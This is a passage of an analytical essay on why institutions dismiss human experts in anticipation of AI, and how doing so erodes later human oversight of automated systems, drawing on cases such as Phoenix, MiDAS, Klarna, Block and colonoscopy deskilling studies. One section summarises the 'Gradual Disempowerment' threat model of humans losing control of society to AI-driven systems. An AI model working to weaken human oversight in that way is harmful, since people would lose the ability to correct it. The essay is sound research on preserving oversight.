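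The strict definition of anticipatory obedience does not fit AI well. Protect Democracy's *What is anticipatory obedience?* (2026) defines it as obeying an autocrat before any direct threat, usually in a climate of fear. Deichmann (2023), in *Introduction to Perils for Science in Democracies and Authoritarian Countries*, uses the term more loosely, accusing scientific journals, grant agencies and university senates of obeying activists in advance, partly out of guilt. The accusation is part of a polemic against diversity policies, and many academics would reject it, but it shows that the term can be used where there is no ruler.

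The term is meaningful, though, only if someone wants something, can punish those who refuse and can learn from those who comply. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz complained that scholars confuse power with force, influence and authority. They used "power" only for cases in which one side can threaten the other with a penalty. There are four main candidates for the power that institutions obey when they defer to AI early.

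Investors fit best because they want higher profits, can sell their shares or press for a new chief executive, and notice how companies respond. They seldom ask for a particular job cut, so executives have to guess what will please them. Axios' *Why CEOs are using AI to scare workers* (2025) describes tough talk about AI and jobs as a signal to Wall Street that a company is keeping up with the trend. But shareholders own the company and executives are supposed to consider their wishes, so Friedrich's rule describes the relationship better than Snyder's account.

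This explanation fits political leaders less well. IRS managers were carrying out an announced policy, but Albania's prime minister made the decision himself. He may have hoped to impress the European Union, which judges Albania's record on corruption, but there is no public evidence that anyone in the EU wanted an AI minister.

Phoenix is a better example, although it did not involve AI. The executives cut functions from the system instead of asking the Treasury Board for more money. If they did so because they expected a refusal, they were anticipating a reaction, and the board had no chance to approve the money. But they may simply have preferred to keep to the schedule.

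Companies that sell AI can persuade their customers, but they usually have no power to punish a customer for waiting. They gain when customers expect a lot of their products, and Axios notes that they have a story to sell. Customers can also reject advice, as Michigan's unemployment agency did when it overruled its own consultants, who had advised it to have an examiner review the system's decisions.

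The last candidate is a belief that AI will take over the work whatever anyone does. Nobody can obey a belief in the sense Snyder meant, because it has no wishes and cannot learn from people's compliance. An executive who cuts jobs because he or she expects them to disappear anyway is acting on a forecast. If the executive also fears directors who share the belief and would regard waiting as backward, then it is the directors' wishes that matter.

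### Obeying in advance inside a company

The comparison works best within an organisation, where a superior can punish people and often leaves them to guess what to do. Axios reports that Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that using AI was now a "baseline expectation". Managers would have to show that AI could not fill a role before hiring anyone for it. Managers who follow this rule are obeying an ordinary instruction, but they obey in advance if a refusal seems so certain that they never ask for an employee they need.

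Suppose a company with a similar rule has 40 teams, and 15 of them need another person, but none of their managers asks for one. The chief executive sees no requests, concludes that AI has filled the gaps and cuts next year's hiring budget, while employees in those 15 teams work late or leave tasks undone. Rulers in Snyder's account learn correctly what people will accept, but this chief executive has formed a false belief about what the software can do and will base the next cut on it.

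People who comply early often say they are protecting others. *The excuses for anticipatory obedience* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2025) quotes the journalist M. Gessen on an example from 2004. Gessen had edited an article by a man who protested against Vladimir Putin's handling of a school hostage crisis. A manager warned Gessen that everyone at the publishing house might lose their jobs if the article appeared. As far as Gessen knew, the Kremlin had made no such threat.

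Dorsey defended the cuts at Block by saying that acting early let the company treat departing employees more generously than it could have in a crisis. That may well be true, but his argument depends on how likely a crisis was, just as the publishing manager's warning depended on how likely the Kremlin was to retaliate.

### Where the comparison misleads

The biggest difference is that compliance makes a government stronger but does not make software more accurate. If enough Austrians had refused to take part in the persecution, Nazi leaders might have learned a different lesson. When Canada dismissed its pay advisers, Phoenix gained none of the functions it lacked, and keeping the advisers would not have made Phoenix worse. An institution that buys AI early does give its maker money to improve the product, but one customer has little effect, and the product may still fail at that customer's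 job.

The stakes are also very different. Snyder and Deichmann describe people who helped a violent regime persecute their neighbours and colleagues. An executive who waits for better evidence about AI risks a lower share price or, at worst, losing their job. Using the same term for both can make an ordinary business mistake sound sinister and the persecution sound less serious than it was.

Using the term also prejudges the decision as wrong. Helping a repressive government before it asks is wrong even if you guess its wishes correctly, but acting early on a forecast about AI can be sensible if the forecast is good and the institution can reverse its decision.

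*How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026), puts much more of the blame on the technology. It argues that AI systems, used as designed, erode expertise, cut short decision-making and isolate people from one another. This could explain how an institution loses skills after it starts using AI, but not losses that came before any system was working, such as Canada's loss of experienced pay advisers.

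### Copying other organisations

Institutions may also act early because others do. Hartzog and Silbey cite a 1983 article by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who asked why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another. One of their answers was that when managers cannot tell which methods work, they copy organisations that seem successful or respectable. DiMaggio and Powell also pointed to pressure from governments and funders, and to managers' shared professional training.

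If institutions defer to AI prematurely because they copy each other, job cuts should come in clusters, and managers should cite their rivals more than their own trials. One such cluster came in autumn 2025, when Target announced 1,800 job cuts, Verizon 15,000 and Nestlé 16,000 within a few weeks, and UPS reported that it had already eliminated 48,000 jobs that year. Fortune (2025) argues that the economy had not changed enough to explain the cuts and regards AI as the obvious reason. The New Republic suggests that executives talk harshly about layoffs partly to show their peers they are just as tough.

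However, a cluster is weak evidence of copying. If a much better AI model comes out in September, twenty companies may test it separately and all cut jobs in November. The individual cases do not show much copying either, since Albania was the first country to give an AI system the title of minister, and Dorsey presented Block as ahead of most companies.

Imitation may explain more about radiology, where hundreds of training programmes with similar professional standards all kept recruiting. Copying can protect expertise or destroy it, depending on what a field's respected organisations do.

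### Promises that become commitments

Sociologists who study expectations offer another explanation. Harro van Lente has shown how a promise about a new technology can turn into a requirement. Engineers or sellers promise that the technology will do something, and managers and funders accept the promise and set money aside. The developers then have to deliver, and anyone who expresses doubt seems to be holding up an agreed plan.

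Moore's law is an example. Chipmakers expected the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, and they helped make that forecast come true by planning their research and investment to keep up with it.

The economic sociologist Jens Beckert applies a similar idea to the whole economy. He argues that when people cannot calculate what will happen, they rely on "fictional expectations", pictures of the future that they treat as if they were true. These expectations need not be false. They give people enough confidence to invest, and that investment may help bring about the future they imagined.

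If this explanation is right, an institution will commit money and staff before it has test results, and then find it hard to back out. This closely matches what happened with Phoenix, where the government cut adviser posts before the software worked. Officials then argued against a delay, partly because they no longer had the money or advisers to keep the old system going.

Michigan, the IRS and Ford each acted as if they already had what they expected from technology. Michigan cut staff a year before MiDAS arrived, although lost federal funding also contributed to the cuts. The IRS relied on a scanning project that was behind schedule, and Ford's executives say they expected too much of automated quality systems.

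An institution can have high expectations of AI and still keep its experts. The Mayo Clinic built up a large collection of AI models while it hired more radiologists. Spending heavily on a system does not always make it work as promised. Canada has spent billions on its Phoenix pay system and is now replacing it.

### The reward from investors

Company executives may cut jobs early because the stock market rewards it. Fortune (2026) reports that UPS's shares rose 8% on the day its chief executive, Carol Tomé, announced the 48,000 job cuts. UPS published its quarterly results the same day, so the cuts may not account for the whole rise. Fortune also cites research by the International Monetary Fund, Deloitte and others finding that publicly traded companies turn to layoffs sooner than private ones.

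If this explanation is right, listed companies would cut jobs earlier than private companies with the same tools and trial results, and their executives would make sure to tell investors. Block announced its cuts in a letter to shareholders, and its shares jumped that evening. The jump shows that there was a reward, but not that Dorsey made the cuts to get it.

Klarna is a weaker example, because it froze hiring almost two years before its shares began trading. Its private investors may still have wanted lower costs, especially after the company's valuation collapsed. The governments of Canada, Michigan, the United States and Albania have no share price to raise, but officials have other rewards for acting early, such as budget savings they can announce at once or, in Rama's case, worldwide publicity.

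### AI as an excuse

Some early cuts may be AI washing, meaning layoffs blamed on AI but made for other reasons. Zillman (2026), in *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’*, writes that companies keep cutting jobs even as profits rise, although AI in many industries is far from delivering the huge productivity gains its makers promised. Lowy Institute's *AI didn’t fire you. The board did* points out that executives, not algorithms, choose layoffs. But executives also make that choice when they sincerely believe AI can do the work, so this doesn't show that a layoff is AI washing.

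If an institution is using AI as an excuse for job cuts, the cuts will often have started before anyone mentioned AI, the lost jobs will not match what the tools can do, and managers will show little interest in whether the tools work. Block and the IRS partly fit this pattern, because both had begun cutting jobs before anyone in charge pointed to AI. Phoenix does not fit, because the planned savings depended on the new software.

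*Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, mixes this explanation with a different one. It describes recent cuts as "workforce optimization disguised as technological inevitability", which suggests that executives are knowingly using AI as an excuse. It also argues that most executives can't tell what AI can do from what needs human judgement, which suggests that they are honestly mistaken. A company could correct an honest mistake by requiring a proper trial before any cut, but an executive who only needs an excuse would treat the trial as a formality.

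A forecast can also prepare employees for job cuts that executives have not yet decided on. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a Yale management professor quoted by Axios, says early warnings about AI have an "inoculation effect" because employees are less shocked when layoffs come.

### Sound planning

Some institutions may act early because they have thought carefully about a good forecast. Those institutions should test what they can, cut staff only where the results support it, keep enough people to change course, and revise the plan when they get bad news.

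Klarna did some of this in customer service, where it measured results with real customers and changed course when quality fell. It did not do so in the other departments where it froze hiring. Block had measured its engineers' productivity gains but published no similar figure for other employees.

Canada and Michigan fail this test more clearly. Canada's executives kept to their plan when their own figures contradicted it, and there is no public record that Michigan tested MiDAS's fraud findings before giving them legal force.

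The table compares the six explanations with the eight cases. The evidence about motives is thin in most of the cases, so a good fit means only that the known facts are what one would expect if the explanation were true.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Fits best | Fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory obedience | People act on a superior's unspoken wishes and do not ask | Canada, possibly, when executives cut functions without asking for more money | IRS, where managers followed announced policy |
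| Imitation | Decisions cluster, and managers cite other organisations | Radiology, where programmes all kept recruiting | Albania, which acted first |
| Promises that become commitments | Money and staff move before tests, and retreat is costly | Canada; Michigan, the IRS and Ford in part | Albania, which gave up little |
| Reward from investors | Listed companies cut first and tell investors | Block | All four government cases |
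| Excuse | Cuts start before anyone mentions AI | Block and the IRS, in part | Canada, whose savings needed the software |
| Sound planning | Tests come first, and bad news changes the plan | Radiology; Klarna's customer service in part | Canada and Michigan |

### Several motives at once

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same decision. Suppose a company cuts 400 jobs and gives AI as the reason. It had hired 150 people too many. Its software can already do the work of another 100, and managers expect it to do the work of 100 more by next year. The chief executive adds the last 50 because investors will like a bigger number. AI is a reason for 200 of the cuts, so a critic who calls the whole cut an excuse is wrong, as is a supporter who credits all of it to AI. Of those 200 cuts, only 100 are based on work the software has been shown to do.

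Block's layoffs may have been a mixture of this kind, but the company has not published figures that would show the proportions. Dorsey could have believed his forecast, wanted a smaller company and expected investors to approve at the same time.

People in the same organisation can also have different motives. A chief executive may expect AI to improve, while the finance director needs savings this year and the department heads are guessing what the chief executive wants to hear. Public statements usually give only one reason, probably the most flattering one.

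Dated internal documents would be the best evidence for telling the motives apart. AI was probably an excuse if a company settled on the size of a cut before anyone had assessed the tools, or if its private forecasts for AI were much lower than its public ones. If managers matched cuts to trial results team by team, planning is more likely.

To test whether companies imitate each other, researchers could also record when each company in an industry cut jobs, when its rivals announced cuts and when better AI models came out. If cuts regularly follow rivals' announcements, even in months with no new model, companies are probably copying each other. Comparing listed and private companies that use the same tools would help show how much investors influence the cuts.

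People's response to a failed trial would be especially good evidence of their motives. A careful planner would postpone the cut, while someone who needed an excuse would go ahead. A manager trying to please a superior might not pass on the bad news. Six days before the launch of Phoenix, the executives in charge told their deputy minister that everything was ready. They may have wanted to please him, but they may also have wanted to protect themselves.

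Friedrich's method offers another test for anticipatory obedience. If executives are afraid to wait, there should be at least a few cases in which a board or investors punished someone for waiting. A few could be enough, because one well-known dismissal could influence hundreds of other executives. If nobody has been punished for moving slowly on AI, executives may fear a penalty that does not exist.

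Phoenix has the best public documentation of the eight cases, because auditors established what the executives knew and when. But the auditors did not examine the decisions that led to centralisation, so it is still unclear why the government dismissed its pay advisers on the basis of a forecast.

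## How early cuts weaken later oversight

When an institution dismisses experts because it expects AI to do their work, it loses people who could have judged whether the AI does that work well. Take a benefits office that lets its most senior examiners go because it expects software to decide most claims. The office loses their unwritten knowledge, such as which employers regularly report wages late. It also stops hiring trainees, so nobody is learning to replace the examiners who stayed. Those examiners mostly approve the software's decisions and seldom work out a claim themselves, so they lose practice. A few years later nobody decides claims unaided, and the office has no human error rate to compare with the software's.

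Some of this oversight capacity is easier to restore than the rest. The office might rehire a senior examiner within months, but training a new one would take years. If it never measured its examiners' accuracy, experienced people would have to recheck the old files, and they may have left by then. The losses also add up, as at the US tax agency, where the AI governance team lost so many people that it suspended its quality reviews.

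### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Some expertise is hard to keep even if an institution tries, because people can't fully explain what they know. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied this problem in nuclear weapons design. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly".

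An article in The Independent describes how the physicists behind the first atomic bomb expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because he expected the design work to be simple. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

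MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that if weapons design stopped and the designers trained no successors, much of this know-how would disappear. A country that wanted the bomb again would partly have to reinvent it, even if it still had all the documents. They thought a ban on nuclear tests could also erode the know-how. The designers would keep their jobs, but they would no longer find out whether their judgement was right.

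Bomb design is an extreme case, and manuals cover far more of the work in a payroll office. But managers may not know how much the manuals leave out until the people who did the work have left. Ford found this when experienced engineers left before the company had built their knowledge into its automated systems.

### Why it is hard to watch a machine

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how the people who stay can also lose the ability to check a system. She wrote mainly about industrial plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails, both of which are harder than they look.

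An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years only watching the process may perform like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

Operators also have trouble monitoring a computer. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, since the operator then has no way to check those decisions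 as they happen.

The problem may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of the people monitoring them, who had once run the plants by hand. Later operators would not have those skills. If that is right, a new system's first years are a poor guide to how safe it will be later, because its overseers are most skilled in those years.

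Much of this argument depends on how quickly staff must respond. A control room may have seconds to act, while a benefits office can pull 200 old claims and give an examiner a week to recheck them. That removes the problem of attention, but the office still needs an examiner who can decide a claim without the software.

Governments often try to make automated decisions safe by requiring a person to review them. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 such policies in 2022 and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because they make flawed systems look safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for mistakes. He would require agencies to produce evidence that human review works before relying on it. Michigan later reversed 44% of the fraud findings in which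 its staff had taken some part, which supports his view.

### Do doctors lose skills when they use AI?

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use, and medicine offers a more direct test of it than Bainbridge had. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, which Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published in a Lancet journal in 2025.

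*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The centres still did some colonoscopies without it, and researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working unaided, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI arrived and 22.4% of 648 patients after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

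Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, doubts that the two groups of patients were similar enough to compare. The study does not make clear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. It also does not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The result is more convincing, however, because the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, and this should have raised the detection rate. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

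A later trial found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

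| Doctors | Unaided colonoscopies | Detection before AI | Detection after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 1,443 | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 2,120 | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 1,154 | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The apparent improvement among the inexperienced doctors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between them. Three of the seven, all with below-average detection rates before AI, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. For the experienced doctors, a fall to about 23% is within the margin of error, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss of skill.

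A three-year study of 53 doctors also shows little sign of deskilling. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in their unaided work, while the weaker ones did not change significantly.

These results make a large, rapid loss of skill look less likely than the Polish study alone suggested. But the Polish and Norwegian doctors had all learned the basics without AI, so neither study tests Bainbridge's concern that the next generation may never acquire the skill.

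### Fewer jobs for beginners

People usually acquire such skills in junior jobs, and some of those jobs are disappearing. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore employed about 19% fewer people of that age than if they had grown as fast as the rest. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

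Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people into the exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them, and the decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. In France, Palladino and four colleagues similarly found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, although total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

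None of this proves that AI caused the decline, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not say that it did. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations falls from 18 to 9 percentage points when they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. The size of the decline is uncertain too. From 2022 to 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

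Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, blame interest rates instead. In *Looking for the Ladder*, they show that job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US central bank began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. They add that a hiring freeze always shrinks the youngest age group most, because no younger workers are moving up into it. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate barely changed. The gap also kept widening after rates began to fall.

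Iscenko and Curto Millet also argue that companies could not have installed AI and reorganised their work around it within months of ChatGPT's release. This is a good argument against the idea that working AI replaced young people so early, but a weaker one against premature deference, because an employer can cut back on hiring as soon as it believes a forecast. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, 29% of executives said their organisations had done this. Still, expectations about ChatGPT can't explain a fall in job advertisements that began before its release.

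Remote work is another possible cause, because junior staff are harder to supervise and teach from a distance. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Taken separately, exposure to AI and to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both were analysed together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared.

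Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with their own data and still found an effect of AI. The management scholar Peter Cappelli told Fortune (2026) that the remote-work paper's measures were "very indirect". But he doesn't blame AI either. He says employers tell him AI is mainly an excuse for layoffs and hiring cuts they wanted anyway.

An industry that trains fewer beginners will have fewer experienced reviewers later, whatever its reason, so the cause matters less for future oversight than for deciding whether employers deferred to AI too early. In the ADP data, employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, so employers seem to want experience while offering fewer young people the chance to gain it.

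### A pause in training, year by year

The effects of a pause in recruitment can take many years to appear. Imagine a profession with 1,000 experts, 8% of whom leave each year. It takes in 80 trainees a year, who qualify after eight years, so the number of experts stays at 1,000. The profession then stops recruiting for four years because it expects AI to take over.

The number of experts doesn't change at first, because people who started training earlier are still qualifying. The last of them join in year eight. For the next four years nobody replaces the experts who leave, and the number falls to 1,000 × 0.92⁴, or about 716. Trainees who start in year five begin to qualify in year 13, but the profession recovers slowly at the normal intake.

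The last column of the table shows what happens if managers resume recruitment only after they see a shortage. They notice the first drop at the end of year nine and start taking in trainees again in year ten. The first of them qualify in year 18.

| End of year | Experts after a four-year pause | Experts if managers wait for a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 920 | 920 |
| 12 | 716 | 716 |
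| 17 | 813 | 472 |
| 25 | 904 | 729 |

Oversight may decline far more than the workforce does. If the profession's daily work takes 700 people and comes first, 300 are left at the start to check results, investigate errors and teach. In year 12, only 16 are left. The workforce has shrunk by 28%, but the time available for checking and teaching has shrunk by 95%.

The pause could turn out well. If AI can do 30% of the daily work by year 12, the profession will need only 490 people for the remaining work and will have 226 left for oversight. It will also have saved the cost of training 320 people. Experts might also postpone retirement, or the profession might recruit from abroad. But whoever orders the pause is betting on what AI will be able to do nine to twelve years later, and for eight years nobody will be able to tell from the number of experts whether the bet is failing. American radiology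 would have faced a similar delay, of about five years, if it had stopped training people in 2017.

### Why managers may not notice

The number of reported errors can fall because fewer people are checking. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 300 of them wrong. Reviewers recheck 2,000 at random, so they find and correct about 60 errors, and 240 reach the public. The office then dismisses half the reviewers. Those who remain recheck 1,000 decisions and, being out of practice, catch only 70% of the 30 errors among them. The monthly report now lists 21 errors instead of 60, while the number that reach the public has risen to 279.

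Even if a manager divided the errors found by the number of decisions checked, the error rate would appear to improve, from 3% to 2.1%. To find the real problem, the office would have to slip in some cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers caught. Skilled staff would have to prepare those cases before they left.

A system can also look better because the people it is compared with have got worse. Imagine that doctors find adenomas in 40% of patients when working unaided, and in 42% when they first use AI. After several years with the software, their unaided rate drops to 34%, while their rate with AI stays at 42%. A trial comparing the same doctors with and without AI would then show a gain of 8 percentage points, although detection is only 2 points higher than it was before the software arrived.

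Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a similar effect may have exaggerated AI's benefits in real trials. Zhou replies that this is hard to establish without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already used AI. A hospital can avoid the problem by measuring its doctors' unaided performance before it installs the software.

### From one institution to a whole society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a whole society could lose control in a similar way. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these systems can't run without human work. For instance, a state that relies on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. That reason would weaken if the state drew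 most of its revenue from AI companies' profits.

Such a change can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. Companies replace people with AI because their competitors do, and the companies that gain most use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further replacement. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could eventually lose so much influence that they could not get it back, and that this could even lead to human extinction.

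Their argument about "anticipatory disinvestment" describes premature deference directly. They argue that when people expect AI to take over a task, companies and individuals have less reason to invest in learning it. Fewer people then have the skill, which makes automation more attractive and more necessary. A forecast can therefore help make itself come true even if the AI is no better than expected.

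So far there is only modest evidence for this mechanism. Anxiety about AI discouraged some Canadian medical students from pursuing radiology, but applications to American programmes showed no large move away from the specialty.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people slowly lose power. Canada's government, Ford, Klarna and the US tax agency each hired people again after poor results, which gives some reason to doubt that the process would run so smoothly.

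But those reversals depended on experienced people who were still available, and they followed visible failures such as unpaid wages or unanswered letters. Gradual disempowerment would be more dangerous if AI performed well enough to keep people satisfied while fewer and fewer of them could manage without it. Kulveit and colleagues describe such a possibility, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence. Its likelihood depends on how capable AI becomes and who controls it, and the loss of expertise in a few institutions is weak evidence about either.

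### Could AI make up for the lost expertise?

AI can take over part of the checking. An office could have a second AI system examine all 10,000 of the first system's decisions. Suppose it flags 500, and experts confirm that 450 of those are wrong. The experts also recheck 200 of the other 9,500 at random and find three errors, which suggests the second system missed roughly 140. They have checked 700 cases instead of 10,000 and have a rough idea of how many errors remain.

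This answers part of Kulveit and colleagues' concern that AI will do too much work, too quickly, for people to oversee. It also means an institution may need far fewer experts. But it can't safely do without them, because the two systems may misread the same rule in the same way. The second system then wouldn't flag those errors, and the office would learn of them only from the random sample or from the people they harmed.

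A second reply is that some skills are not worth preserving. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) compare medical AI with calculators and autopilots. Across 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. If that gain is real, a patient could be better off with a doctor who relies on AI than with one who never used it, even if the first doctor's unaided skill has declined.

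Letting a skill lapse is safe only while the software works, or if someone notices when it doesn't. A broken calculator is usually easy to notice, but a missed growth looks the same on the screen as healthy tissue. Bainbridge recommended for this reason that automatic systems should "fail obviously". It is safer to let a skill lapse if the tool's failures are easy to spot and there is another way to do the work. Zhou's hospital tried an AI system for three months, saw no significant improvement and did not continue with it. That choice was easy because its doctors could still work without the software.

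Good oversight may also require different skills from the ones AI replaces. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that when software reliably spots polyps, doctors can focus more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which polyps matter. This is plausible, but it may not happen by itself. Another letter in the same exchange cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors using AI moved their eyes over less of the image and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps.

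Institutions probably can't train people only in the new skills. Bainbridge argued that operators who learn about a process only in a classroom won't understand or remember much of it, because that knowledge develops through use. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Van de Sande and colleagues likewise want hospitals to schedule sessions with the AI switched off and to track doctors' results separately with and without it. Studies have not yet shown how many such sessions a doctor needs, and each one takes time that the AI was supposed to save.

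## When acting early is reasonable

Keeping experts in practice costs money, and so does waiting for proof that an AI system works. An institution that waits too long can do as much harm as one that acts too soon, so a fair rule has to account for both harms.

### The case for acting on a forecast

Large institutions change slowly. Canada planned its Phoenix payroll system in 2009 and launched it in 2016. An agency that starts preparing only when AI has proved itself may be years late. The technology may also have changed by the time the proof arrives. Sweden's trial of AI in breast screening took almost five years to produce its main result.

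Some decisions have to rest on a forecast. If trainees take eight years to qualify, a profession is betting on what AI will be able to do eight years from now, whether it keeps recruiting or stops.

AI has also advanced faster than many cautious forecasts predicted. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task it completes successfully half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra recounts a prediction made on 14 January 2026 that the longest horizon would rise from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of exceeding about 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised the year-end forecast to more than 100 hours.

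AI is now speeding up its own development. METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused most of the acceleration. After seeing that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI.

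A company may also lose customers before its own trial ends if its competitors cut their costs first. Dorsey cut jobs at Block partly because he expected most companies to do the same within a year.

Delay can also hurt people whom the current system serves badly. In the Swedish trial, screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If a programme that screens 100,000 women a year postponed such software for a year, it would find about 140 fewer cancers that year. It would find some of them later, and some might never have caused harm, but others would be harder to treat by the time they were found.

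This last argument supports using AI early, which an institution can do without cutting staff early. The Swedish programme got its extra detections with at least one radiologist reading every mammogram. An institution acting on a forecast can likewise buy software, clean up its records and retrain people, while keeping its experts in case the forecast is wrong.

### What the pace of progress can tell an institution

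The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

Even an exact horizon would not show whether software can decide a benefits office's claims. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear goals that a computer can score. The human times are also closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the job. METR's chart does not measure whether AI can replace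 whole departments, yet according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually do so.

Progress is slower where success is hard to check. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new test of AI models. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's.

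Fast progress is a good reason to expect a better system next year, but it is only weak evidence that that system will handle a particular job. It can even be a reason to wait, since an institution that waits a year will have much better models to choose from.

### A simple decision rule

Suppose a benefits office expects new software to do the work of 100 examiners. It can dismiss them now, or first run a one-year trial that would show whether the software works. Dismissing them now saves a year of salaries, *k*. If the software then fails, the office loses *C* through wrong decisions, backlogs and rehiring. The probability that the software works is *p*.

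If the office cuts now, it saves *k* either way and has a 1 − *p* chance of losing *C*. If it waits, it gives up *k* but avoids *C*, because it discovers the failure while the examiners are still there. On average, cutting now is better only if *k* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as:

*p* > 1 − *k*/*C*

With *k* = 10 million and *C* = 50 million, *p* must exceed 0.8. Suppose the office would bear only 20 million of the loss, and claimants who are wrongly refused or paid late would bear the other 30 million. If the office counts only its own costs, it will cut whenever *p* exceeds 0.5.

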